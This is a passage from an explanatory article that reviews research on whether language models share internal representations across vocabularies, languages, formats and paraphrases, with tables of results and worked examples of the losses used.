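Two further experiments show that the models had the capacity for a better solution than ordinary training from random vectors found. In one, Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical vectors at the start and let them diverge during training. In the other, they trained a model on one vocabulary, duplicated its token vectors and continued training for 2% of the original number of steps. Both models did as well as one with a single vocabulary.

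### When the copies merged

As a possible remedy, Howe and Wingate trained models on paired texts, which gave a passage in one vocabulary and then repeated it in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but those with few vocabularies didn't get better at predicting ordinary text. At 1 billion parameters, a model with eight vocabularies improved only once pairs made up half the training data, and a model with two got slightly worse.

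The translation task may have been too easy to make the model merge the copies. Each token has exactly one counterpart, so a model can copy the token at the matching position and look up its counterpart without using any grammar. Translating English into Python requires much more, so these results may underestimate the value of natural pairs.

Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, can make pairs more effective. With six vocabularies and 75% paired data, strong weight decay produced a sharp improvement, but with five vocabularies it had no effect. The improvement came without a clear rise in cosine similarity between matching activations, so cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much the copies share.

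A more direct method adds a loss that pulls matching activations together. If u is the average middle-layer activation for a text in one vocabulary and v is the average for the same text in another, the contrastive loss is

−log [exp(s(u, v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u, v_k)/τ)],

where s measures similarity, τ is a constant and the sum covers v and the activations for other texts. The loss is low when u is closer to v than to the others. The table shows the final loss above that of a single vocabulary, using 32 texts per comparison. The two approximate figures follow from the reported share of the gap that the method closed.

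| Vocabularies | Excess loss, ordinary training | Excess loss, contrastive training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | None |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | About 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | About 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

After contrastive training, the model with eight vocabularies predicted text better than the one with two. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation. More copies waste more capacity, which might strengthen the pressure to merge them. But comparing each text with 512 others instead of 32 closed 43% of the gap, so the failure with two vocabularies also depends on the details of the method. Most of these results come from a single training run each.

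### Languages and formats in ordinary data

Real languages share names, numbers and many pieces of words, which should make merging easier. To measure how much a model shares between languages, Howe and Wingate compared three models: one trained on English alone, one on English and Chinese in the usual way, and one on both languages with separate vocabularies. The usual bilingual model predicted English only slightly better than the one with separate vocabularies. These results cover only the first 5,000 training steps of models with 87 to 620 million parameters, so larger or longer-trained models may share much more.

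Larger models still show signs of separate storage. Howe and Wingate cite a 2024 study by Maxim Ifergan and colleagues in which models with about 7 billion parameters could recall over three times as many facts in at least one language as in the average language.

Different formats within one language can even compete. Howe and Wingate presented facts about 15,000 invented people as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. A model with 35 million parameters then had to complete facts in the biographies.

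| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, one vocabulary | 18.8% |

Both models trained on the two formats answered nearly all the questions correctly, so they had stored the facts, but they couldn't retrieve most of them when completing a biography. Separate vocabularies reduced the interference, though part of their advantage may come from the extra parameters that a second set of token vectors provides for storing facts.

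### Connecting two pathways without merging them

*Reasoning Compartmentalization*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares reasoning problems written in a formal language with logically identical ones in natural language. Models were consistently less accurate on the natural-language versions. The two forms activated largely separate internal representations, and learning in one form transferred only weakly to the other.

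The researchers then trained models to translate the natural-language problems into the formal language. This improved reasoning considerably, but the representations stayed largely distinct and transfer remained limited. Interventions on the activations led them to conclude that reasoning improved because training strengthened the connection between two separate pathways (better *routing*), not because it merged them.

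In the marble problem, such a model might convert the sentences about Mia and Leo into "x = 27, y = x + 15" and then use the same computations it uses for formulas. The activations for the sentences could still be quite different from those for the formula. But if the model regularly solved prose problems this way, further training on formulas should also help with prose. The limited transfer suggests that the model converts prose to formulas only part of the time, or that training on formulas mostly improves steps that the converted problems skip.

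Formal wording isn't always easier. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), four models answered questions about family relationships more accurately when the facts were stated in concrete kinship terms than in an arbitrary vocabulary. The gap often narrowed when the models had time to reason before answering. The easier form may be the one a model was trained on more for that task.

### From graphs to prose

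The order of training also affects what carries over. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems such as finding the shortest time to prepare a salad when some steps can overlap. The answer is the total duration of the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. They wrote each problem in prose, as a graph and as Python code, then trained models on one form and tested them on all three. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training on graphs or code alone didn't reliably improve performance on prose.

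Two stages of reinforcement learning worked better. In this method, a model produces several answers and training favours the correct ones. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prose problems.

| Training | Accuracy on prose |
|---|---|
| Prose, 40 steps | 0.538 |
| Prose, 80 steps | 0.698 |
| Graphs, 40 steps, then prose, 40 steps | 0.782 |
| Prose, 40 steps, then graphs, 40 steps | 0.431 |
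| Code, 40 steps, then prose, 40 steps | 0.382 |
| Graphs and prose mixed, 40 steps | 0.382 |

Starting with graphs helped, so the model learned something from them that was useful for prose once it had practiced some prose. Training on graphs after prose left the model worse at prose than 40 steps of prose alone, which suggests that the graph training overwrote part of the skill. Starting with code also hurt. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model learning slowly from code, which left it with a weak foundation.

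The three forms require slightly different work. The graph version states that the task is to find the longest path, and the code version includes the algorithm, but in the prose version the model has to work out that it needs the longest path. After training on graphs alone, the model added up all the durations in the prose problems. It may have learned the procedure without learning when to use it. Lin and colleagues didn't examine activations, so we can't tell whether the training order that worked produced a shared mechanism or better routing.

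They interpret successful transfer as a form of analogy, because accuracy on a test problem correlated more strongly with how closely the best-matching training problems resembled it than with how many similar training problems there were. But the two correlations were nearly equal. For transfer from prose to graphs, they were 0.148 for resemblance and 0.124 for number, a small difference for 225 test problems.

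### One program for many variants

Researchers can train a model to write out the structure that the variants share, rather than hope for transfer. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, did this with GSM8K problems and variants that have different numbers but need the same program. A model that has grasped the structure should write the same program each time and change only the inputs. They fine-tuned two models on programs, using either the original problems or versions with variables in place of names and numbers. Both kinds of training gave similar results, and the table shows those for Llama-3.1-8B trained with variables.

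| Result on GSM8K | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original problems | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Drop from originals to variants | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Original right, at least one variant wrong | 431 problems | 212 problems |
| Original and all variants wrong | 20 problems | 48 problems |

In the last two rows, answers that are correct after rounding count as correct. Fine-tuning made results more uniform within each group of variants, but the average drop hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues call this "consistency without correctness". The gains didn't carry over to solutions written in ordinary language or to the harder problems in the MATH benchmark.

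That description understates what the model learned. Of the 1,121 original problems, it solved about 937 before fine-tuning and 989 after. Subtracting the problems where it failed a variant leaves about 506 that it solved in every version before fine-tuning and 777 after, if rounding doesn't change the scores on the originals. So the model became consistently right on many more problems than it became consistently wrong on.

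The remaining drop also has other causes. Automatically rounding the programs' answers raised accuracy on the variants by 8.5 points, which is most of the 13.7-point drop. Some of the failures that rounding fixed are real errors, since a model that calculates 3.2 books should know that the buyer needs 4. But about 8% of the GSM8K variants had wrong reference answers, partly because of rounding. Even a perfect model would appear to lose about 8 points on the variants, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing faulty items changed the drops only modestly.

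A model's consistency can differ from its accuracy because consistency measures only whether its answers to equivalent versions of a problem agree. Suppose two models each answer ten versions of each of ten problems, and both get 80 of the 100 right. The first fails two versions of every problem, while the second gives the same wrong answer to every version of two problems and gets the rest right. Only the second is perfectly consistent. A model that gives the same answer to every question is also perfectly consistent, whatever its accuracy.

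### Training for agreement

A loss that rewards only agreement can produce exactly that model. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, to respond alike to paraphrases. If p and p′ are its probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the original question and the paraphrase, their consistency loss is

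L_con = ½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)].

If the model assigns "yes" a 90% probability for one wording and 40% for the other, the loss is 0.65. The loss is 0 whenever the two probabilities match, even if both answers are wrong. When trained on this loss alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore added a term for the correct answer y,

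L = L_con + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)],

where λ sets the weight of accuracy. On 158 questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that flipped under paraphrase fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 questions to 7. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a loss of three questions. On another set of X-rays, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose by 3 points.

The researchers chose which layers to train after finding a feature (a direction in the activations) in layer 17 that changed between some paraphrases. But training the early layers reduced the differences between paraphrases more, so the best layers to train are evidently not always the ones where a difference is visible.

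Agreement on the training questions may also fail to generalise. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared several training methods in four models, including one that penalises differences between output probabilities and one that uses a contrastive loss on activations. Neither of these reliably reduced how much results on individual examples varied with phrasing, and their gains didn't carry over to new kinds of data. Simply training on several phrasings raised accuracy most.

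Sadrieh suggests that the phrasings interfere during training. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions. This is weak evidence of interference on its own, since random directions would conflict in half of the parameters with two phrasings and in three quarters with three. One of Sadrieh's methods keeps only the changes in the majority direction. If three phrasings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary training averages all three to 1.33, while this method averages +3 and +2 to 2.5. Such methods nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models with little loss of accuracy.

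For longer answers, researchers usually train with a loss that compares the probabilities of each token. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses this kind of loss but does not establish whether it makes the final answers agree more. Two solutions can use different words and reach the same answer, or differ in a single digit and reach different answers.

### Distinctions that training can erase

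Training for invariance is harmful when it removes a difference that matters. The layer 17 feature in MedGemma may track such a difference. It responded strongly to four questions about whether a collapsed lung was present, and not at all to four about whether the doctor could rule one out. These two kinds of question need opposite answers. A model trained to ignore the feature might change its answer less often between paraphrases but confuse the two kinds of question. Including pairs of these questions in training, with their opposite answers, would penalise this confusion.

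A similar risk arises when a model learns to replace a story with its abstract structure. Having learned to ignore surface details, it could miss a one-word change that alters the structure. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2026), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to abstract school mathematics problems in this way and found that reinforcement learning taught the skill better than supervised fine-tuning alone. Their tests changed names and numbers and added distracting remarks, none of which affects the structure. An earlier version of the paper (2025) leaves for future work changes such as "older" to "younger", which turn an addition into a subtraction.

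Researchers can also push activations towards those for an abstract version of the problem without retraining the model. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a separate network trained on English. In English, the adjusted models were 9 to 17% more accurate than on purely abstract problems, although the study treats accuracy on those problems as an upper limit. Either the adjustment does more than imitate the abstract version, or choosing the best-performing adjustment strength inflated the results. In languages with little training data, accuracy reached only 83 to 90% of the supposed limit.
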